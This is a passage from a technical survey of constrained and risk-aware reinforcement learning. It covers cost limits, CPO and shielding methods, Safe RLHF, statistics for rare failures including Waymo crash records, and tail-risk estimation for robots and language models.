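The algorithm starts with $\xi=0$ and learns the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises $\xi$ in small steps, relearning from the previous estimates after each step, until the risk from some state of interest exceeds the limit. For the robot, $\xi$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, so the policy switches from the long corridor to the short one at $\xi \approx 0.002$. With a 3% limit, the algorithm would stop there and return the policy that takes the long corridor.

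Their first experiment used the 36-square grid with error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and the other was in the safe corner. Reaching either goal earned a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the risk limit was 13%. The lowest-risk policy kept all 25 harmless squares within the limit and had an average value of 0.442. The highest-value policy reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$ with a policy between these two that also kept all 25 squares within the limit. The convergence proof did not cover this case because the risk was undiscounted, but the policy stabilised as the learning rate fell.

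In the tank task, the controller had to keep a tank's outflow near 0.8 and its level between 0.25 and 0.75 over 16 steps of random inflows. Li and colleagues had solved the problem analytically in 2002, assuming a known linear process and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki used two controllers, one that observed the tank's level at each step and one that followed a fixed schedule. They trained each controller ten times and tested each trained version in 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the target outflow for two required probabilities of keeping the level in range throughout a run.

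| Method | 80% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, analytical | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, observes the level | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The controller that observed the level did much better than the analytical solution, but it had information that the analytical solution did not use. In the fairer comparison, between the two fixed schedules, the learned schedule did better than the analytical one at 80% reliability and worse at 90%. The main advantage of learning is that it does not require a linear process or normal distributions. In the full problem, which added limits on two concentrations with inflows from two different regimes, the algorithm still found a range of policies. The lowest risk among them was 6.2%, so none would have met a 5% limit.

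Neuneier and Mihatsch's variability-averse algorithm always held the outflow at its target. It could not respond to the risk of breaching the tank's limits, because a breach ended the run without lowering the return.

### Limiting each change to the policy

A learner can also choose each update so that the next policy stays within the limit. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J_c(\pi')=J_c(\pi)+\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_C(s,a),$$

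where $A_C$ is the cost advantage under $\pi$ and $d_{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under $\pi'$. The learner has runs of $\pi$ but not of $\pi'$, so it does not know $d_{\pi'}$. If the two policies are similar, they visit similar states, and $d_\pi$ is a good substitute. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that relates the difference between two policies' expected returns to an average divergence between the policies.

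Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) maximises the predicted reward of the next policy under two constraints. The policy's predicted cost must be within the limit, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, must be below a small number. The policies that meet the second constraint form a trust region.

Suppose the robot currently takes the short corridor on 10% of trips, so its risk is 2.3%. The remaining allowance of 0.73 percentage points lets the share rise by $0.0073/0.0292=25$ percentage points, to 35%. If the trust region limits each update to 5 points, the learner reaches 35% after five updates and stays there. CPO can settle on the best mixture without oscillating. The prediction is exact here because the robot makes its only choice at the start, which it visits on every trip. When early actions affect which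 states come later, the prediction's error grows with the size of the update.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* distinguishes the theoretical update, which improves the return and satisfies the constraints, from the practical algorithm that approximates it. According to *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), the algorithm uses linear approximations of the reward and cost around the current policy, and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. Errors in the cost estimates add to the approximation errors. If the critic's cost estimates are too low, the update will break the limit even when the approximations are good.

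CPO is also slow because each update involves inverting a large matrix. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) proposes FOCOPS, which starts by finding the best update among all possible policies, where the solution is nearly a formula. The method needs only first derivatives. The paper reports that FOCOPS earns higher rewards than CPO on simulated control tasks while approximately satisfying the cost limits.

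### Filtering actions with a risk budget

A shield is a filter that changes a policy's actions before they take effect. A shield that blocked every action with a risk above the limit would rule out the robot's best mixture, as Brahmanage and Kumar's budget method does. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by filtering the probabilities of actions instead of single actions.

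Their algorithm, ProSh, adds a risk budget $x$ to the state, which starts at the cost limit or slightly below. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy takes the action for which this is smallest. The main policy proposes a distribution over actions and assigns part of the budget to each. An action's share must at least equal the critic's estimate for it. If the average assigned risk $t$ exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action, whose estimated cost is $q$, with probability

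$$\frac{t-x}{t-q}$$

Suppose there is no discounting and the main policy always proposes the short corridor. If the budget is 0.03, the shield switches to the long corridor with probability $(0.0490-0.03)/(0.0490-0.0198)=0.65$. The robot then uses the short corridor on 35% of trips, which is the best policy.

After an action, the next budget is the lowest estimated cost from the new state plus the amount by which the assigned risk exceeded the action's estimated cost. If the budget falls below the lowest estimated cost, the shield allows only the backup action.

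Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\Delta$ is the backup critic's largest error in any state and action. This holds for every policy that the algorithm runs, including during training. But with a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 in a single estimate raises the bound by 20. The critic's errors are also likely to be largest early in training, when the learner most needs the protection. The printed training target for the backup critic gives extra weight to the lower of two cost estimates, although underestimation is the dangerous direction for a cost.

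The proof that the shield does not exclude the best policy covers only deterministic processes. In a process with chance events, the fixed rule for updating the budget gives every possible next state the same surplus, although the surplus may increase the return more in some states than in others. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning how to divide the surplus.

### Guarantees during and after learning

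A learner's final policy can meet the limit even if many of the policies it tried during training did not. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. Stooke and colleagues therefore aim to keep the expected cost within the limit in every round of training.

A primal-dual learner that starts with $\lambda=0$ will usually exceed the cost limit while it learns. The multiplier grows only by $\eta$ times the excess cost, so the excess has to add up to $\lambda^*/\eta$ before the penalty reaches its best value $\lambda^*$. In the example with $\eta=1000$, the robot spends 27 rounds in the short corridor. If each round takes 1,000 trips, it crashes about 1,320 times, compared with 810 at a 3% risk. A larger step size or a high starting multiplier would reduce the harm, but in Stooke and colleagues' tests, raising the step size $K_I$ far enough lowered rewards.

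CPO and ProSh offer some protection in every round, subject to approximation errors and the accuracy of the critic. Geibel and Wysotzki's method offers none until learning ends, because even the search for the lowest-risk policy involves visiting error states. With any method, one can test the finished policy on new runs. A policy with a true crash rate of exactly 3% would show a rate above 3% in about half of such tests, so it makes sense to train with a slightly stricter limit than the required one.

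### Benchmark results

In the first Safety Gym comparison, Ray and colleagues found that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO, even though CPO has stronger theory behind it. Stooke and colleagues improved on those results with PID control.

A 2025 comparison by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used six tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite. The Lagrangian and PID methods used TD3, a learning algorithm that reuses old transitions. PPO-Saute adds the remaining cost budget to the state and changes the reward when the budget runs out. The table shows whether each method's cost stayed within the limit during training.

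| Task and limit | ProSh | Lagrangian | PID | CPO and FOCOPS | PPO-Saute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10 | Within | Over | Within | Over | Within |
| Hopper, 10 | Within | Over | Over | Over | Within, highest reward |
| PointCircle, 10 | Within after an early period | Over | Over | Over | Within, lower reward |
| CarCircle, 10 | Within after an early period | Over | Over | Over | Within, lower reward |
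| PointGoal, 5 | Within on average only | Over | Over | Over | Within, very low reward |
| CarGoal, 5 | Within on average only | Over | Over | Over | Within, very low reward |

ProSh had the best balance of reward and cost in most of these tasks, although CPO and FOCOPS got higher rewards in both Goal tasks. The evidence is limited because ProSh's developers ran the comparison, with only three repetitions per task. The other methods used the settings supplied with OmniSafe, which may not suit limits of 5 and 10 because OmniSafe's own tests use a limit of 25.

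Meeting a cost limit is also difficult outside this comparison. In Bethell and colleagues' 2026 tests, cost exceeded the limit in most tasks with each of the three cost critics. Many of the excesses were small, and a limit of 5 violations in a long run is strict, but current algorithms do not reliably keep even the average cost below the designer's limit.

### A cost limit for language models

Developers have applied the same method to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict a reward from the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high reward. A single reward has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Josef Dai and colleagues separated the two goals in 2023 with Safe RLHF.

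In "Safe RLHF", annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness comparisons. A cost model was trained on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The language model was then trained to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below zero, using a multiplier that gave cost more weight when its average was too high. Each answer counts as one run with a single cost at the end, so no costs are summed over steps.

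Because safe answers have negative costs, they can offset unsafe ones. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero and the policy meets the limit, although 10% of its answers are unsafe. A designer could limit the share of unsafe answers directly by using an indicator cost for answers that the cost model scores as unsafe. This limit would still depend on the cost model's accuracy, and training can push the language model toward harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Dai and colleagues repeated data collection and training over three rounds, which let annotators label the kinds of answers that the updated model produced.

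## How much data rare severe events require

Every method that keeps expected cost under a limit needs an estimate of that cost. The delivery robot crashes on a few per cent of its trips, so a few thousand trips give a good estimate. For an event that happens once in a million runs, a similarly precise estimate takes about 100 million runs. A designer who can't collect that many runs has to produce failures artificially, usually in a simulator, or make an assumption about the tail of the cost distribution.

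### Runs needed for a given precision

For an indicator cost with probability $p$, dividing the standard error of the average over $n$ independent runs by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

When $p$ is small, the relative error is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare failures are.

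| Probability of failure | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.0490 (short corridor) | 1,900 |
| 0.0198 (long corridor) | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million |

Rare events can make up most of the expected cost if they are severe enough. Suppose a robot does €10 of damage on 5% of its trips and €1 million of damage on one trip in a million. Its expected cost per trip is €1.50, with €0.50 from the small accidents and €1 from the large one. After 10,000 trips, there is a 99% chance that the large accident has not happened. The estimated cost per trip would then be about €0.50, with an apparent standard error of 2 cents. The true standard error is about €10, but data without a large accident cannot reveal this.

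### Bounds after a clean record

Even if no run has failed, an upper bound on the risk is possible. With a failure probability of $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.0003.

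Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012 for the same data. It uses only the fact that the cost lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest variance such a cost could have. Lowering that bound to 0.0003 would take 16.6 million clean runs. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives a bound of about 0.0009 for the original data.

Under the rule of three, a policy must complete 3 million runs without a failure to show that it meets a limit of one failure per million runs. A policy whose true failure rate equals the limit would pass this test only 5% of the time, and even a policy ten times safer would fail it about a quarter of the time. A bound can still be computed after a failure, but its numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 with one failure and to 6.3 with two.

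The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same and that the designer sets the number of runs in advance. Developers often fix a fault after each failure and start counting again. If they test ten versions, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of completing the runs without a failure, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

When costs are severe, the bound on expected cost is the bound on the probability multiplied by the largest possible cost. If one run could do up to €1 million of damage, 10,000 clean runs show only that the expected cost is below about €300 per run.

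A designer usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as engineering analysis. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, argues that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already had. It concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence. For example, suppose the failure rate per run is either one in a million or one in a thousand. After 3,000 runs without a failure, someone who initially considered both rates equally likely would still give the higher rate a probability of 4.7%. Someone who initially gave the higher rate a probability of 10% would now give it about 0.6%.

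### What driverless cars' crash records can establish

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than this. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% with the same confidence would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the required distances, so test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

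The largest record now comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives 95% intervals for the reduction. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals assume the human rate is exact.

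| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Three serious crashes are too few to measure Waymo's rate precisely. It could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. But three are enough to show that the rate is well below the human rate, because human drivers would have had 58. Showing that a risk is below a much higher benchmark takes much less data than estimating the risk precisely.

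Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had no serious crashes in 67 million miles, the same rule gives an upper bound of 0.045, clearly below the benchmark of 0.15.

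Waymo's mileage almost equals the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumes no deaths, but its cars have been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to an Arizona news report, *Data*. If every death counts regardless of fault, a record with one death needs about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Waymo added 50 million miles in the latest quarter, and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

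The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has independently checked Waymo's claims. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) gives the underlying count of 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, which puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. To make the comparison fair, IIHS researchers read the incident reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

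These intervals cover only chance variation in the number of crashes. The human benchmark for injuries includes a correction for unreported crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that the uncertainty in this correction is hard to calculate. The comparison also leaves out freeways and places that get a lot of snow. Waymo updates its software, so the record averages over several policies, while the next passenger rides with the latest one.

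### Why learned estimates need more failures

A cost critic can't extract more information about rare failures than the data contain, and it often uses that information poorly. For example, suppose a state's true risk is one in a million, and a tabular critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each outcome. A failure raises the estimate from about 0 to 0.1, which is 100,000 times too high. After 200 harmless visits, the estimate has fallen below one in a billion. Its average over a very long time is correct, but at almost any moment it is far too low.

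Neural networks usually train on a buffer of recent steps. If the policy fails once in 110,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, a buffer of the last million steps contains a failure less than 1% of the time. When it does contain one, only about one in 3,900 batches of 256 steps includes the failing step. The other batches push the critic toward predicting zero cost everywhere.

A network can thus forget a danger it has already learned. Zachary Lipton and colleagues described the resulting cycle in 2016. Once a policy has learned to avoid a catastrophic state, new data no longer contain that state, the network's estimate for it drifts, and the policy returns to it. They trained a second network to predict imminent catastrophes and penalised the policy when it came close to one. The stored unsafe states in Gao and colleagues' algorithm serve a similar purpose. Replaying old failures more often also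 helps the network retain them, and giving each replay a smaller weight keeps the average correct. But replay adds no new failures, so an estimate based on three failures still has a relative error of about 58%.

### Making failures frequent and reweighting

With control of a simulator, a designer can raise the probability of dangerous events and then weight the results to correct for the change. This is importance sampling again, but now the environment's probabilities change instead of the policy's. If $\tilde P$ is the altered transition probability, each transition has the weight $w=P(s'\mid s,a)/\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)$. Multiplying the temporal-difference update by it gives

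$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,w\,\big(c+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big),$$

which has an average change of zero at the true expected cost.

If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing in a 20-step corridor, its risk is about $5\times10^{-8}$ per step. A simulator that raises the risk to 5% per step makes it crash on 64% of trips. A crash on the first step has a weight of one in a million, and later crashes have higher weights because the robot is more likely to reach those steps in reality than in the simulator. Estimating the real crash risk with a relative error of 10% then takes about 70 simulated trips, instead of 100 million ordinary ones.

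The example makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who knows the crash chance per step can calculate the answer directly. Importance sampling is useful when the designer knows how often an event happens but not what it leads to. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) covers rare events whose probability does not depend on the policy's actions, although their consequences do. It proves that its reweighted learning algorithms converge and tests them on random MDPs and a large network-planning task.

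For driverless cars, the danger usually comes from other road users. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues therefore trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, then reweighted the results by how likely those manoeuvres are in ordinary traffic. Almost every step in ordinary traffic is uneventful, so they removed such steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The estimated crash rate depends on their model of how people normally drive, because the weights use that model's probabilities for ordinary traffic.

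A designer who alters the wrong probabilities gets a misleading estimate. If half of all failures come from head-on collisions and half from brake faults, and the simulator makes only the collisions more frequent, a few thousand runs will almost certainly contain no brake fault. The estimate will be half the true risk, and its apparent error will be small.

### Splitting runs that approach failure

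Splitting spends more simulation time on runs that are already going wrong, without changing any of the probabilities. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the method in 1951 for particles passing through a shield. The steps are as follows.

1. Choose a score that measures how close a state is to failure, and a series of rising levels.
2. Start many runs and save the state of each one that reaches the first level.
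3. Start new runs from the saved states, and save those that reach the second level.
4. Repeat until runs reach failure, and multiply together the shares that passed each level.

Suppose a robot fails once in a million runs, and the path to failure is divided into six levels so that a tenth of the runs started at each stage reach the next level. With $n$ runs per level, the squared relative error is about $6\times9/n$. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, about a 3,000th of the 100 million that ordinary simulation needs. The saving is smaller if many saved states come from the same few runs, or if some states are much more dangerous than others at the same level.

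Splitting needs a simulator that can save a state and restart from it, with randomness that makes the restarted runs differ. It also needs a graded score, such as the distance to the nearest wall. A cost critic could provide this score. A poor critic would slow the method but would not bias the result. A sudden failure, such as a wheel coming off, gives no warning that the score could measure.

### Learning to search for failures

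In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated racing car that could hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. They did not use splitting because their failure signal was binary. In the typical case, the humanoid was trained for fewer than 300,000 runs and then fell once in 110,000 runs. Testing it for another 300,000 runs would still leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

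Their method trains a network $f(x)$ to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition $x$, which is the shape of the track for the car and the initial posture for the humanoid. The finished policy fails too rarely to provide training data, so they use data already collected while training earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. To find a failure, the algorithm draws many starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk and repeats this until the policy fails.

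To estimate the overall risk, the algorithm must also sample less dangerous starts, because a moderately safe start that occurs often can account for many failures. If $p(x)$ is the natural probability of a start, the variance is lowest when the algorithm draws starts in proportion to

$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The algorithm draws a start $x$, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk, runs the policy from each accepted start, and weights each failure by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. A start with 100 times the predicted risk of another therefore gets 10 times as many runs relative to its natural frequency. Multiplying the average by the overall acceptance rate gives an unbiased estimate as long as $f$ is never zero where failure is possible. An inaccurate $f$ only increases the variance.

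| Task | Car, random testing | Car, learned search | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate risk within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure is much easier than measuring the probability of failure, because a search needs to find only one weak point, while an estimate has to account for all of them. The second row also uses a loose standard, because at a rate of one failure in 110,000, the 510,000 random runs contain fewer than five failures on average.

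In another test, Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 of the policies had never failed, so the tester could only choose among them at random. The learned method selected a policy that was more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on earlier policies failing in ways similar to how the final policy fails. A car that reaches high speed only at the end of training may fail in corners that its slower versions took easily. If the network assigns a very low risk to starting conditions that lead to such failures, the estimate will usually be too low when runs are limited, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest also running random tests, and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. The tester must also be able to choose the starting conditions. If failures come from chance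 events during the run, such as a gust of wind, every start is about equally risky and the method is no better than random testing.

### Extrapolating from large costs to extreme ones

Extreme value theory estimates the tail from costs that are large but not extreme. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability of a cost above $u+y$ is then

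$$\Pr(C>u+y)\approx\Pr(C>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. Both come from the observed costs above the threshold. This requires no simulator, but it does require graded costs. An indicator cost is always 0 or 1 and has no tail to extrapolate.

The result is very sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs cost more than €1,000, and $\sigma$ is €500. The estimated probability of a loss above €20,000 is about one in 2.4 million if $\xi=0.2$ and one in 53,000 if $\xi=0.4$. These two cases are hard to distinguish with 200 observations, because the estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.09.

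In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) use this method to find the policy with the lowest CVaR. They chose extrapolation partly because importance sampling requires knowing which way to alter the simulator, which may be unclear for a portfolio of complex financial contracts. In each round, their algorithm runs the current policy, uses a statistical test to pick a threshold, fits the Pareto distribution and calculates CVaR from it. It then changes each policy parameter slightly and repeats the calculation to find which direction lowers CVaR.

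In the first experiment, each round had 2,000 runs and the target was the average cost of the worst 0.2%, so a plain average would use only four runs. The new algorithm approached the best policy faster than one based on plain averages, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. But the simulated costs followed a Pareto distribution exactly, which guaranteed that the key assumption was true.

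In the second, more realistic experiment, a bank had sold a stock option and had to decide how much of one type of risk to hedge over 26 weeks to lower its average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. Davar and colleagues simulated a million paths for each hedge ratio and estimated that the best ratio was about 0.60. Their algorithm came closer to this ratio than plain averaging did with 1,000 or 10,000 runs per round, especially with 1,000, where the worst 0.1% is a single run. Neither algorithm converged to the best ratio, because both estimates are biased in small samples.

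Both experiments had one policy parameter. Each additional parameter requires another full set of runs in every round, so the algorithm is impractical for a neural network with a million parameters. Davar and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies a similar idea to a language model that will receive far more queries after release than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each query a score based on the probability that it produces a harmful answer, and studies how the highest of these probabilities, $Q(n)$, grows with the number of queries $n$. It assumes that

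$$-\log Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-b},$$

with $A$ and $b$ fitted to the test queries. If the highest probability were one in a million among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 100,000 queries, the formula would predict about one in 460 among 10 million. The paper reports successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as it tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. Its method needs a probability for each query, not just one answer. This is feasible because a tester can ask the same question many times or, for a specific answer, calculate its probability from the model. The paper acknowledges that the test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

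*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory to forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a risk above a threshold. It tested these forecasts on 309 harmful questions with 25 paraphrases each, using a random 30% of the paraphrases to forecast results for the other 70%. This is much easier than forecasting what real users will ask, because nearly every question would have had paraphrases in both groups and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first.

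### Harms that no data or cost function contains

A record with no failures is evidence even about dangers that nobody anticipated. If a robot fell down a stairwell that its designers had overlooked, an observer who checks whether it arrives intact would still count the fall. After 10,000 trips without a failure in the real building, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 0.0003 on the probability that the robot fails to arrive intact on a given trip, whatever the cause.

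The faster methods lack this protection. If the simulator has no stairwell, the simulated robot never falls down one, and reweighting cannot recover an event whose simulated probability is zero. Splitting and learned search have the same limitation because they explore the same simulator. Extreme value theory can predict losses larger than any on record, but only if they follow the same distribution as the smaller ones, which may not be true of a battery fire when the recorded losses are scrapes and dents.

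The Arizona report, *Data*, gives an example of a danger missing from one set of crash records. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data contained no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the company evidently had other reasons to act, and an estimate from those records would have put the risk at zero.

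Harms missing from the cost function are harder to detect because they add nothing to the recorded cost of a run. To match police records, Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If one of its cars braked suddenly and two other vehicles collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the broader criticism that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching it has a crash cost of zero, so the expected cost of such incidents would stay at zero however many miles of data were collected.

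## What an expected cost hides about severe outcomes

Suppose that under one policy the delivery robot scrapes the furniture on 10% of its runs, at a cost of 1. Under another it never scrapes anything, but on 0.01% of runs its battery catches fire, at a cost of 1,000. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.1, so for any limit on expected cost, either both meet it or both exceed it.

| Measure | Scraping policy | Fire policy |
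|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of any cost | 10% | 0.01% |
| VaR at 1% | 1 | 0 |
| VaR at 0.005% | 1 | 1,000 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 |

Tail measures can separate the two policies, but the answer depends on the chosen level. The fire policy is safer by VaR at 1%, because far fewer than 1% of its runs have any cost, but the order reverses at 0.005%. The fire policy is ten times worse by CVaR at 1%, since one in a hundred of its worst 1% of runs ends in a fire. The policies tie by CVaR at 10%, because the worst 10% of runs includes every run with a cost, so CVaR is just the expected cost divided by 0.1. A designer who looks only at the worst 10%, as several of the studies below do, would see no difference between the scrape policy and the fire policy.

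### What a limit on the mean guarantees

If costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality says that at most a fraction $\mathbb{E}[C]/w$ of runs can cost $w$ or more. Those runs alone add at least $w\Pr(C\ge w)$ to the expected cost, and the other runs cannot lower it. With an expected cost of 0.1, at most 10% of runs can cost 1 or more, and at most 0.01% can cost 1,000 or more. The scraping policy reaches the first bound exactly and the fire policy reaches the second, so the expected cost alone cannot give a tighter bound in either case.

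At the limits researchers use, a limit on expected cost gives only a weak guarantee about severe outcomes. With a limit of 25, a tenth of all runs could cost 250 each if the rest cost nothing. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy that costs $L$ in 5% of runs and nothing in the rest. Its expected cost is $0.05L$, so it meets a limit of 25 even when $L$ is 500. In general, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs can be as high as the limit divided by $\alpha$. To guarantee an average of at most 25 over the worst tenth, a designer who controls only the mean would have to limit it to 2.5.

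Trained policies can come close to these extremes. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past a hazard, with a limit of 15 on its average number of steps in the hazard. In 300 test runs the average was 14.3, within the limit, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 141.8. With an overall average of 14.3, the worst tenth could average at most 143, so almost all the cost came from those runs.

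Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They ran each trained policy 100 times. The worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the mean cost alone would have shown the problem. The exception was CPO on the task PointGoal1, which had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139 and accounted for 73% of the total cost.

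### Dangerous starting states and clustered violations

Expected cost also averages over starting states:

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s_0}\mu(s_0)\,V^\pi(s_0).$$

Suppose 99% of the robot's trips start on a level floor, where the risk of a crash is 2%, and 1% start on a ramp, where the risk is 60%. The average risk is 2.6%, which meets a 3% limit. If the starting state were a patient's condition and the policy set a dose, a treatment could meet the same limit while harming 60% of patients with a rare kidney disease.

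CVaR over all runs has the same defect, because it depends only on how often each total cost occurs. With an indicator cost, CVaR at 10% is 0.26 whether the risk is concentrated on the ramp or spread evenly over all starts. Optimisation can even encourage concentration, since a learner with a single limit on overall risk gets the most reward by taking risks where each unit of risk adds the most reward. Geibel and Wysotzki prevent this by requiring the limit to hold from every starting state of interest. Applying their rule takes enough runs from each of those states, however rare they are in normal use.

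A sum of costs also doesn't show whether violations happen consecutively. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths along the edge of a forbidden zone. The total costs are similar, but the longest unbroken stretch inside the zone is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones. This is clearly true when a patient is deprived of oxygen, but eight knocks may damage a parcel equally however they are spaced.

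Their metric divides the longest streak in each run by the run's length, takes the highest value in each batch of runs, and averages those values over batches. In their tests on a simple two-dimensional task, some algorithms collected ten runs per round of training and others collected one. If each round counts as a batch, algorithms that collect ten runs will tend to score worse even when their runs are just as safe, because the highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value.

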